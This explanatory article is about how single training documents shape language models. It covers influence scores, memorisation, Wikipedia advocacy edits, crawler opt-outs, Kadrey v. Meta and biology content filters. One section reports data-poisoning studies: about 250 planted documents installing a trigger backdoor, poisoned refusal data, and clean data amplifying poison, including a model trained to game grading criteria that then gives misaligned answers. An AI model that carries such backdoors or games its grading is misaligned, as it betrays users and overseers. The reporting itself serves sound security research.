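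$$\lVert \theta_T - \theta_t \rVert^2 - \lVert \theta_T - \theta_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Suppose a model has one parameter, which is now 4 and will be 10 at the end of training. A step from 4 to 5 reduces the squared distance to the final value from 36 to 25, so its contribution is 11. A step from 4 to 3 would instead increase it from 36 to 49, so its contribution would be −13. The researchers divide each step's contribution among the texts in its batch according to their gradients.

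They applied this to 18 training runs of Pythia and PolyPythia, families of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Each run has 154 saved versions. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. For most of the first half of training, at most about 1% of texts pushed the model away from its final parameters, but near the end 8% to 10% did.

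The kind of text that was most useful by this measure also changed during training. Literature was relatively prominent among the top contributors early on, while science and computing became more prominent later. This shift was broadly similar across model sizes and random seeds, and it fits the common practice of adding more mathematics and code towards the end of pretraining.

The measure doesn't require choosing an output, but it relies on distance between parameters, which Speck and Shepard's experiment showed is a poor guide to behaviour. A model may still learn something from a text that pushes it away from its final parameters, and those parameters are only where one run happened to stop. When Nishida and colleagues instead measured progress towards much earlier versions of the model, the rankings changed markedly. When they scored the same texts by their effect on predictions in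 particular subjects, the shift from literature to science did not consistently appear.

The scores are also approximate, because the researchers had only saved versions of the model and not every training step between them. In a 70-million-parameter model, the scores' correlation with the exact contributions was 0.62 early in training and 0.95 late in training. The exact contributions were calculated by assuming a simpler training algorithm than the one Pythia's developers used.

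### What a score can support

Influence scores are most useful for ranking documents by their effect on one output. A ranking can suggest where an answer came from or which group of texts to remove in a retraining experiment. It is much weaker evidence of the size of a document's effect, partly because many methods deliberately discard that information. Long passages tend to have large gradients and would otherwise fill the top of every list, so TrackStar rescales all gradients to the same magnitude. Without this rescaling and a separate correction for curvature, TrackStar would have found a supporting passage in the top ten for only 1.5% of facts.

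The scores also don't add up to the effect of removing a group. In the example of the five numbers, removing both 8 and 10 lowers the mean from 6 to 4, a change of −2. The formula gives −0.4 for the 8 and −0.8 for the 10, a total of −1.2. Even the exact effects of removing each number alone, −0.5 and −1, add up to −1.5, because removing either number increases the effect of removing the other.

The scores for the whole training set add up to zero. For 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, they are 0.8, 0.4, 0, −0.4 and −0.8. The same is true of any model at the exact minimum of its average loss, whatever the output, because the documents' pulls cancel out there. Since there would be no trained model without training data, the scores cannot be shares of a model's total value, to be divided among the people who wrote its training text.

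Some people hope to use influence scores to pay authors. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken estimates could lead to unfair compensation or the removal of harmless text. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) raises the possibility that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about a dataset.

Past influence is also an unreliable guide to what a developer should train on next. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out that text that helped build an ability may add little once the model has it, while text that did little at first may become useful after the model has learned the basics. They propose using influence scores to form hypotheses about which properties make text useful, then testing those hypotheses on new data against filters that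 take less compute to run, with total compute held equal.

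## How a small number of pages can leave a lasting mark

One ordinary page usually has too small an effect to detect in the finished model. A few pages can matter much more if training repeats their text, if little else covers their subject, or if they pair a rare cue with a response that nothing else in the corpus contradicts.

Repetition helps because exposures can add up. Suppose that each exposure improves some prediction by an amount $g$, and that a share $r$ of the improvement so far survives until the next one. Right after exposure number $n$, the total improvement is

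$$g\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) = g\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

If each exposure to a text adds an improvement of $g$, and the model loses half of its accumulated improvement before the next exposure, the total stays below $2g$ however often the text appears. If the model loses only 1%, 250 exposures add up to about $92g$. Real forgetting is less regular, but the sum explains how an effect too weak to detect after one exposure can become obvious after a few hundred, provided that the training in between does little to undo it.

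### Copies and verbatim recall

The clearest sign that a text was repeated in training is that the model can recite it. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on passages from its training set. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given the opening, reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly.

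The passages appeared in the training set between 2 and 900 times. Models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies. The share they reproduced rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 5 copies to 50 would add about as much as going from 50 to 500. The share was about 19 percentage points higher for a model ten times as large.

Lucky guessing explains little of this, since a GPT-2 model trained on different text completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The largest model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450, so a model may have memorised a text even if it doesn't reproduce it from a short prompt.

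Texts with hundreds of copies may be easier to memorise for other reasons, such as simple or formulaic wording. Newer experiments avoid this problem by inserting comparable passages different numbers of times. Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 103 billion tokens that included book excerpts repeated 1 to 128 times. They then gave the model 100 tokens from an excerpt and checked whether it assigned the exact next 32 tokens a probability of at least 0.1%. It did so in about 1% of tests. The rate was very low for excerpts with few copies and rose with repetition, with diminishing returns.

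In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into training data up to 256 times each, choosing the number of copies at random. They trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less when it trained on the larger corpus. This suggests that memorisation depends on the inserted text's share of the corpus as well as the number of copies.

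Memorisation also depended on when the texts appeared in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted them only during the first quarter, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not memorised them. Inserting them only during the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them throughout training.

How many copies of a text it takes to affect a model also depends on how the effect is tested. For Wikipedia passages in one 8-billion-parameter model, four copies were enough to lower the loss measurably, but verbatim recall began to rise only at 16. After training on 16 copies of a biography, the same model could almost always supply a missing detail if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but it did much worse if the prompt gave only the person's name. For some benchmarks, a single copy of a test question was enough to raise accuracy, although training on some of the questions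 did little or nothing for accuracy on the others.

### One page often arrives as many

Other sites often copy popular text, so a model may see the text of a single page many times during training. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that duplication in large web datasets follows a power law, with a small share of the text appearing very many times.

Deduplication removes many but not all of these copies. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that deduplicated training sets still contain near-copies, paraphrased templates and pages that repeat each other's content. For example, a company's press release might survive as a dozen news stories, each with a new first paragraph and a few altered sentences.

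Such near-copies still reinforce one another. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers inserted altered versions of a passage into a model's training text, then measured how well they could detect that the model had trained on the passage. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

| What the training text contained | Detection score |
|---|---|
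| One exact copy | 0.59 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten versions with 4 tokens changed | 0.87 |
| Ten versions with about a third of the tokens changed | 0.68 |

Even ten heavily altered versions of a text left a stronger trace in a model than one exact copy. Counting only identical copies can therefore greatly understate how often a text appears in a model's training data.

For facts, rewording may even help. Wei and colleagues trained another 8-billion-parameter model on paraphrased biographies instead of identical ones. When the biographies appeared many times, this model was better at recalling details from a name alone. A model could therefore learn a page's facts better if many people quote and summarise the page than if they only copy it, though most of that effect would come from the other people's pages.

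### How many mentions a fact needs

Models also answer a question more accurately when more of their training documents are relevant to it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. For BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, accuracy on trivia questions rose from 25% with about 10 relevant documents to more than 55% with about 10,000.

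On a similar set of questions, people who could read the background text did best on those with the fewest relevant documents, so the questions about rare facts were not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model after removing every document relevant to a sample of questions, and these documents made up about 30% of its training corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but only a little on those with few, because the original model had rarely answered those correctly.

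When few pages cover a topic, each page has less competition, but its facts are no easier to learn. A model may therefore learn almost nothing about a village from the only page that describes it.

The counts are also rough. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of the relevant documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, so ten relevant documents may include three or four that state the fact. Collecting more text of the same kind may not help much, because different training sets tend to cover the same facts well. Across five datasets, the rankings of questions by number of relevant documents had correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

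Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, controlled the number of exposures exactly by training models on biographies of invented people. They measured knowledge in bits. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities, for example, takes $\log_2 67{,}200 \approx 16$ bits. Models could store about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures.

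These figures describe how much a model can hold when the facts fill its capacity, so they do not mean that a single fact needs 1,000 mentions. They suggest that storage space is not the main obstacle to learning rare facts. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, a 7-billion-parameter model could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate that puts capacity higher, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

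Junk text made rare facts much harder for models to store. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk and compared the results with those of models trained on the useful text 100 times without junk. With junk mixed in, models trained on the useful text 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge. With 300 exposures they stored a third as much, and with 1,000 the loss was small. Adding a marker to the start of every useful text, much like the name of a reliable website, reduced the twentyfold loss to about twofold.

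This complicates the finding by Mohri and colleagues that large models can tolerate bad text. They mainly measured average loss, which could hide damage to a model's knowledge of facts that appear only a hundred times. However, the biographies are artificial, and real junk text may interfere less.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar result with more natural training text. Researchers inserted invented facts during the pretraining of 360-million-parameter models. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Larger models learn more from each exposure, so these figures are a poor guide to how many a leading model needs.

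Factors other than frequency also affect whether a model learns a fact. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models learned some facts mentioned only one to ten times and forgot others mentioned more than a thousand times. A rare fact has a poor chance of being learned, but there is no fixed minimum number of mentions.

### Wikipedia edits and animal welfare

Advocates have an interest in whether a few well-placed pages can change what a model associates with a subject. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, studied a group called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, who had made 125 edits to 115 pages, adding sourced material about animal welfare to articles on topics such as restaurants, supermarkets and politicians. Brazilek and colleagues, who disclose ties to animal welfare research organisations, conclude that these edits have already shaped how leading models handle the subject,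 but their experiments do not establish this.

The researchers first applied TrackStar, the influence method described earlier, to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They gave TrackStar 36 edited sections about animal welfare and 36 other sections from the same articles. The edited sections made up 68% of the top five results for questions about animal welfare. For other questions about the same companies and people, they made up 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

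This shows that the method can match sections to the questions they suit. The model may not have learned anything from the edits, though, because TrackStar can give a high score to a passage that was never in the training data.

In the other tests, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model further on the edits. One version of the training set had 118 edited passages and 118 random chunks of Wikipedia. In all five runs, the ten passages with the highest estimated influence on questions about animal welfare were all edits. The researchers also trained one model only on the edited passages, which reached a perplexity of 8.4 on animal welfare text, and another only on the random chunks, which reached 12.4. The original model's perplexity was 11.9.

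These models did learn from the edits. But the comparison text had nothing to do with animal welfare, so almost any passages on the subject might have had the same effect. The abstract describes the test text as held out, but the methods section describes testing the models on the same two sets of passages they trained on. The tests also didn't measure what a chatbot tells its users.

The largest difference between these experiments and real training is the size of the training set. Brazilek and colleagues argue that the effect would shrink only by a factor of two to five in a leading model, because developers give Wikipedia extra weight and train on it more than once. Their calculation compares the size of a leading model's corpus with that of the original Llama model, but they measured the effects after further training in which the edits made up half or all of the text.

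If the edited passages average 500 tokens and a developer includes each of them nine times, they make up about 1 in 28 million tokens of a 15-trillion-token corpus. That share is roughly 14 million times smaller than one half. The edits could still have some effect, but the experiments give no reason to expect one of similar size.

Brazilek and colleagues also point out that news stories and press releases repeat many of the same facts, which would reinforce the edits. This repetition makes a model more likely to learn about, say, a supermarket's broken promise on cage-free eggs. But it also makes the edits less important, since the model could have learned the same thing without them. To measure the edits' effect, someone would need to train one model on Wikipedia as it was before the edits and another on the edited version, then compare their answers.

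Edits with specific commitments, organisations and dates ranked highest more consistently than scorecard ratings or brief statements of a politician's position. This makes sense because a model can't predict such details, and poorly predicted tokens produce a stronger training signal.

### One writer's persona

A single writer with many pages might be more likely to influence a model than a group with 125 edits. In *You Should Write More Online*, Gwern reports that current models have a "Gwern" mentor persona, which often appears when a conversation turns to the model itself. Janus, another pseudonymous writer, traces the persona to Gwern's early essays on GPT-3, an OpenAI model released in 2020. Gwern says few other people were seriously asking at the time what it is like to be a language model.

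The explanation is plausible because few other people wrote about the essays' subject, and the essays all used the same name. Other people have presumably quoted and discussed the essays too, which would add to the repetition.

But nobody has measured how often the persona appears, or trained a model without Gwern's pages to see whether it goes away. Models could have learned the same character from other people's descriptions of Gwern. There is also a selection effect, because writers who left no trace in a model have nothing to report. The case is a good reason to run an experiment, but it is only weak evidence of what the result would be.

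### Why 250 documents were enough

The best evidence that a few documents can change a model's behaviour comes from research on data poisoning, the placing of documents in a training set to change how a model behaves. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data for each. The documents taught the models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger.

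The measure of the attack's success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. An increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. The increase was more than 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents worked about equally well in a 600-million-parameter model and in the largest model, even though they made up 0.0035% of the smaller model's training tokens, more than 20 times their share for the largest. Most earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the corpus.

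Larger models may learn more from each example, which could offset the extra clean text and explain part of the result. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of text, Souly and colleagues also trained the smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, which made little difference to the attack.

The researchers found the same pattern with a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched languages about equally often, regardless of the share. In another experiment, they poisoned the examples that teach an assistant to refuse harmful requests. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data, even when the clean data grew from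 1,000 examples to 100,000.

The sum at the start of this section suggests why the number of poisoned documents can matter much more than their share of the corpus. A larger corpus puts more clean text between the poisoned documents, but it does not reduce the number of training steps that include one. Clean text that never contains the trigger should do little to change the model's response to it. The surviving share $r$ then stays close to 1, and the effects of the exposures add up.

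The passage in Speck and Shepard's experiment was more like an ordinary page. It entered training once, and its effect on the model's predictions then faded. It used common words in common patterns, so every later batch adjusted the model's predictions of such words. Each backdoor, by contrast, had 250 exposures and almost no competing text.

The poisoning results are harder to reconcile with those of Wei and colleagues, who found that a larger corpus does weaken memorisation. One likely reason is that a model must learn many specific details to recite a passage, but only one simple rule to produce gibberish after a trigger. The measure of success may also hide some weakening, because an attack that scores 200 when it needs only 50 could lose much of its strength and still count as a success. Finally, the models in the main poisoning experiment grew along with their training sets, while Wei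 and colleagues compared models of the same size.

When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive post-training. They also tested only simple behaviours, and a more complex one might take more documents. The result is strong evidence against judging the risk only by the percentage of training data that is poisoned, but it doesn't establish that 250 pages could change any behaviour an attacker chose.

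### Small edits to existing documents

An attacker might also try to change a model by editing documents already in its training set, without including explicit examples of the behaviour they want. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Infusion*, using influence functions to choose which documents to edit and how.

Rosser and colleagues altered 100 of the 45,000 training images for a small image-recognition network, then repeated the last of its ten passes through the training data. They aimed to make the network mistake a chosen test image for something else. The probability of the intended mistake rose in all 2,000 trials, by an average of 23 percentage points. The network gave the researchers' chosen answer 37% of the time, up from 10%.

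The effect on language was much weaker. The researchers edited 100 children's stories used in the last stretch of training an 8-million-parameter model, to make it predict one animal where it would normally predict another. The chosen animal's probability usually rose, and it rose more than those of other animals, but it overtook the original prediction in only about 0.1% of cases. Some edits also turned the stories into obvious nonsense, which a filter might catch.

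The difference fits the idea that competing text limits the effect of a few documents. The model kept learning how to use ordinary animal names from the thousands of other stories, whereas models in the backdoor experiments learned nothing about the trigger from the clean text. Rosser and colleagues found that their method worked best at strengthening patterns the model had already learned, but had trouble changing confident predictions.

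The effect on the image network also generally shrank as the researchers retrained it for longer. This is to be expected, because influence functions describe small adjustments to a finished model better than training from the start. Rosser and colleagues say there is no good evidence that current attacks of this kind would survive full pretraining or post-training.

### When clean text makes poisoned text stronger

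Clean text can sometimes make poisoned text more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which poisoned examples had almost no effect until the researchers added harmless ones. All of these experiments used fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model on a small dataset.

In one experiment, the poisoned examples were 5,000 lists of numbers written in reply to a user called Michael. A copy of the same model had generated the lists under instructions to answer only in German, although they contained no German. Earlier research had found that a trait can pass between copies of a model through data unrelated to that trait, an effect called subliminal learning.

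A model fine-tuned only on the 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 ordinary lists, written for other users, the model answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and none of anyone else's. The extra training time doesn't explain this, because training on the 5,000 lists alone for just as many steps produced no German. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German at most 4% of the time.

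The effect also appeared without subliminal learning. A model trained on 600 examples with obsolete bird names rarely wrote like someone from the nineteenth century. After the researchers added 20,000 examples with current bird names, it did so in 72% of its replies to Michael. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming its grading criteria under a prompt that encouraged this. Under that prompt, a model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time. The rate was 15.7% when the poisoned examples made up a fifth of the training set and ordinary answers made up the rest.

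Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the number lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always appear together, so nothing indicates which of them goes with the German trait. Training tends to link the trait to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and so it does not appear in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The share of the trait that appears when a user mentions the name is

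$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name.

With 5,000 poisoned examples alone, $L = 0.03$ when $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76, while adding unrelated text, with $q = 0$, leaves it at 0.03. These numbers resemble the experimental results, but the researchers chose $a$ and $c$ for illustration, so the resemblance is weak evidence for the explanation.

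The experiments supported some of the formula's other predictions. The German replies disappeared when Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean lists with general instructions and answers, and also when they removed the names from all the examples. A minimum amount of poisoned text was still necessary, which for the main model was about 500 examples alongside 100,000 clean ones.

Clarke and colleagues got these results by fine-tuning two language models, with about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and a small image classifier. They did not test pretraining. The clean text in a web corpus is far more varied than 100,000 lists in the same format, and Souly and colleagues found no sign that more clean text strengthened their backdoors. But where the effect does occur, a filter that scores documents one at a time could easily miss it. Even a developer who trained a test model on only the suspicious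 documents might conclude that they were harmless.

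## Removing whole sources, and what one book is worth

Even if every page in a corpus has a negligible effect on a model, removing many pages together can do real damage. To see how small effects add up, suppose that a model's loss falls as the 0.1 power of the number of training tokens. The exponent is a round number for illustration. Removing a share $f$ of the tokens then multiplies the loss by

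$$(1-f)^{-0.1} \approx 1 + 0.1f \quad \text{when } f \text{ is small}$$

Dropping one 1,000-token page from a 10-trillion-token corpus therefore raises the loss by about one part in 100 billion, which is too small for any experiment to detect. Dropping half the corpus, or 5 billion such pages, raises the loss by about 7%. For a model with a loss of 2.5 nats, that is 0.18 nats, more than 100 times the smallest difference in average loss that Speck and Shepard could reliably have detected.

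Adding up 5 billion single-page effects gives only 5%. The true total is higher because each page matters more when fewer others remain, and the gap grows as more of the corpus goes:

| Share of corpus removed | Sum of single-page effects | Rise in loss by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 5% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 9% | 26% |
| 99% | 9.9% | 58% |

These percentages are probably too high for a real model, because the formula ignores the part of the loss that no amount of text can eliminate. It also assumes that nothing replaces the removed text.

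A more serious problem is that the formula counts tokens as if all pages were interchangeable. It doesn't account for overlap between sources, which makes losing any one of them matter less, or for subjects that only one source covers.

### Websites that opt out

Website owners already remove whole sources from training sets by using robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site crawlers should avoid. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, by researchers at two Swiss universities, measures how honouring these requests affects model performance. It defines the data compliance gap as the difference in performance between a model trained on a full corpus and one trained on the same corpus without the sites that have opted out. This gap is the counterfactual effect of all the removed pages together.

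The researchers started with FineWeb-Edu and removed every page from sites that were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025. Common Crawl had respected opt-outs when it collected the pages, but many site owners opted out later, especially from mid-2023. The removal cut the number of tokens by 8%. The sites that lost the most pages mainly covered news, science and technology, and health.

They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version. The average score on ten benchmarks was 42.5% with the full corpus and 42.8% with the compliant one. They also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not these had opted out, which cut about another 4% of the tokens and gave an average of 42.6%. Scores did not fall even on questions about political claims and facts that change over time, where news articles should help most.

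Overlap between sources probably explains much of this. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 tokens with a New York Times article. In the compliant corpus, 0.267% still did, often because other sites had republished the text. Removing the newspaper's site and all the others that had opted out therefore eliminated only about a quarter of the matching documents.

The near-zero gap is imprecise because each score comes from a single training run. The compliant model scored 5.3 points higher on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, for no obvious reason, and averaged about 0.3 points lower on the other nine benchmarks. Both models scored only 32% on MMLU, not far above guessing, so there was little academic knowledge to lose.

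Both models also trained on the same number of tokens, a small fraction of the 4.5 trillion in the compliant corpus. The experiment therefore tests whether other pages can replace the ones that opted out, but not how losing 8% of good pages would affect a developer who needs all of them.

Specialised knowledge suffered more. The compliant model did noticeably worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims written to mislead a model. To study particular fields, the researchers took models trained on compliant text and added back the opted-out pages from one field during the last stretch of training. The table gives scores on two tests, one based on biomedical research papers and the other on claims about health and science:

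| Total training | Text in the last stretch | Biomedical papers | Health and science claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | Compliant only | 57.4 | 41.5 |
| 100 billion tokens | With medical pages | 57.0 | 42.1 |
| 1.7 trillion tokens | Compliant only | 61.4 | 44.5 |
| 1.7 trillion tokens | With medical pages | 63.0 | 46.9 |

Adding the medical pages clearly helped only in the longer training run, by 1.6 and 2.4 points. Scores also moved by about a point when the added pages were unrelated to the test, so this is only suggestive evidence of a medical gap. Such a gap is plausible, though, because fewer websites are likely to repeat the details of a medical paper than those of a news story.

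The researchers also wrote 1,000 questions about specific New York Times articles. The model trained on the full corpus answered 28.9% correctly and the compliant model 27.5%. The researchers interpret this as a loss of knowledge, but a difference of 14 questions could easily be due to chance.

Honouring opt-outs currently seems to reduce a small model's general ability very little. The researchers leave open whether the loss would be greater for larger models, or if many more sites opted out.

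### Training only on openly licensed text

A compliant corpus still contains a lot of copyrighted text, because it keeps every page whose owner has not blocked crawlers. A stricter approach is to use only text that is in the public domain or licensed for anyone to reuse.

*The Common Pile v0.1* introduces such a dataset and trains two 7-billion-parameter models on it, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which took similar amounts of compute to train.

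This is good evidence that a developer can build a useful model without unlicensed text. It is weaker evidence of how much unlicensed text adds, because the two families of models differ in other ways, including how their developers filtered and mixed the data. Llama 1 and 2 also date from 2023, and leading developers now train on many times more text. Openly licensed sources may not be large enough to supply that much.

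### One book in court

Meta trained Llama 1 and 2 on data that included Books3, a collection of books. Thirteen writers whose books were in it, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued the company in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Meta argued that its copying was fair use, which American law allows without permission. Judges weigh four factors in deciding whether copying is fair use, and the most important is usually whether it harms the market for the original.

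The authors suing Meta argued that it had deprived them of licence fees. Meta replied that no market for licences could form, partly because one book is worth so little to a model. Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) calls a single book's contribution to performance "infinitesimally small and negligible", citing a declaration by the company's expert witness, Ungar.

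That passage gives no percentage, but a figure has circulated with the argument. Nick Vincent, who writes about the value of training data, quotes a description of one book changing performance on standard benchmarks by "less than 0.06%", a change "no different from noise". He agrees with the AI researcher Lucas Beyer that such a number means little without context. A reader would need to know how much scores vary between experiments, how large the model was, how long it was trained and which benchmarks it was tested on.

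The figure makes more sense as a limit on what the test could detect than as an estimate of a book's effect. A 100,000-token book is one part in 100 million of a 10-trillion-token corpus. By the formula above, dropping it would raise the loss by one part in a billion, or 0.0000001%. Loss and benchmark scores are different measures, but a test that can only rule out effects above 0.06% is far too coarse to detect an effect that small. If each book did contribute 0.06%, 2,000 books would account for more than the model's entire performance.

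The authors mainly disputed the inference that because one book contributes little to a model, there is no market for licensing it. In *Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment* (2025), their lawyers argue that Meta ignored collective licences, in which a publisher gets its authors' consent and sells access to many books together. They cite a Meta strategy from June 2024 that aimed to get about 10% to 20% of Llama 4's text through licensing, and Meta's estimate that OpenAI was spending over $230 million a year on licensed data. They also cite a warning in an internal Meta message that if the company licensed a single book, "we won't be able to lean into the fair use strategy".

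If the loss follows the formula, removing 99% of a corpus does about six times as much damage per page as removing one page. Pricing each work by what the model would lose without that work alone therefore undervalues the whole collection, which supports the authors' position. A developer could also use this reasoning to refuse to pay each author in turn, even if the model would be much worse with none of their books.

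Meta's better argument is that the deals would be expensive to negotiate. Its lawyers say authors usually keep the relevant rights, so licensing enough books could take hundreds of thousands of separate negotiations, each over a work of very little value to the model. A collective licence would avoid much of this cost, but someone would first have to gather the rights.

Judge Vince Chhabria's June 2025 ruling for Meta did not depend on how little one book contributes to a model. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), he held that copyright does not entitle the plaintiffs to fees for a use as transformative as this one, meaning a use with a new purpose. It therefore made no difference whether a licensing market existed or what a single book was worth in it.

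Chhabria did consider books valuable as a group, calling them "especially valuable training data" because they are long, consistent and generally well written, which helps a model work with more text at once. He also wrote that everyone agrees models work better with more high-quality text. He supported this by citing a part of Ungar's declaration that includes the paragraphs Meta had used to argue that one book is negligible. A single book can be negligible even if the whole supply is valuable.

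He also expected a model trained only on public-domain books to perform significantly worse than one also trained on copyrighted books. The results from *The Common Pile v0.1* are some evidence against this, but they come mostly from benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding, and Chhabria was discussing the ability to write books.

That ability matters for the argument he considered the authors' most promising, that models could flood the market with competing books. He found that they had presented almost no evidence for it. Among other things, they had not compared the threat to their sales when developers can train on their books with the threat when developers cannot. That comparison would require a counterfactual experiment on a model's ability to write competing books, and a benchmark test with one book removed would be nearly useless for it.

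A book's effect on benchmarks is also a poor guide to whether a model can recite it. Neither side's expert got Llama to produce more than 50 tokens from any of the authors' books. But Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book* describes far greater recall of one very popular novel. Differences this large could make it harder for authors to sue as a class, because a court must first find that their situations are largely similar.

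The ruling on training binds only the thirteen authors. AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc* reports that by April 2026 the case had moved on to the claim that Meta illegally shared pirated books with others while downloading them. That claim doesn't depend on what Llama learned from the books.

A newer lawsuit may reopen the question of what one book is worth. The law firm Holland & Knight (May 2026) described a complaint in which publishers accuse Meta of copying millions of books and journal articles to train Llama. A publisher can sue over a large catalogue at once, so it would not be enough for Meta to show that any one title made no measurable difference.

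## Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

A content filter removes text on a subject wherever it appears, so it can take out nearly every page that teaches a particular thing. Dropping a newspaper's site from a training set usually leaves much of the same news in the data, because other sites carry it too. Developers mostly use content filters to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

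The alternative is to let a model learn the subject and then train it to refuse related questions. But the knowledge stays in the parameters, and people keep finding prompts that bring it out. O'Brien and colleagues argue that refusals and input filters can plausibly work only when users reach a model through a service that its developer monitors. An open-weight model has public parameters, so anyone can download it and train it further until it stops refusing.

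### How a content filter works

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from about 24,000 scientific papers on dual-use biology and 66,000 on other biology. Both sets came with WMDP, a benchmark that measures dangerous knowledge indirectly, using questions that are not themselves dangerous.

The filter's first stage is a blocklist. The researchers had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, pick out technical terms from the dual-use papers and check that each term was relevant by itself. They dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. The filter flags every document that contains at least two of them. Looking up words takes little computing time, which matters with 410 million documents to check. About 92% of the pretraining documents pass this stage.

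In tests, the blocklist caught 98% of the documents on dual-use biology, but it also flags a lot of harmless text, because a page of public health advice can easily contain two of the terms. The second stage is therefore a classifier, a small language model that estimates the probability that a flagged document is about the hazardous subject. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, and a classifier trained on those alone might have missed the same information in another form, so the researchers had a model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles. The classifier scores long documents in chunks, and one high-scoring chunk is enough to remove the whole document.

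Someone then has to choose the threshold. Suppose that missing a hazardous document does harm $c_{\text{miss}}$ and losing a harmless one does harm $c_{\text{loss}}$. If $p$ is the probability that a document is hazardous, removing it is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{loss}}}{c_{\text{loss}} + c_{\text{miss}}}$$

O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105. If the classifier's probabilities were accurate, this would suit a developer who considers missing a dangerous document about 94 times as bad as removing a harmless one. At this threshold, the two stages together removed about 5% of the midtraining documents, compared with 2% at a threshold of 0.5.

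The blocklist alone is much cruder than the blocklist followed by a classifier. It removes 8.42% of pretraining documents, compared with 0.94% when a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 checks the documents it flags. The classifier therefore classifies about eight in nine of the flagged documents as probably harmless.

Finally, the developer has to replace what the filter removed. Otherwise the filtered model would train on less text, or on text with less science in it, and might score worse for that reason. In midtraining, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

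Running both stages on all the text took 0.83% as much compute as training the model. About half of that went on generating the rewritten examples, which a developer could reuse.

### What the filtered models lost

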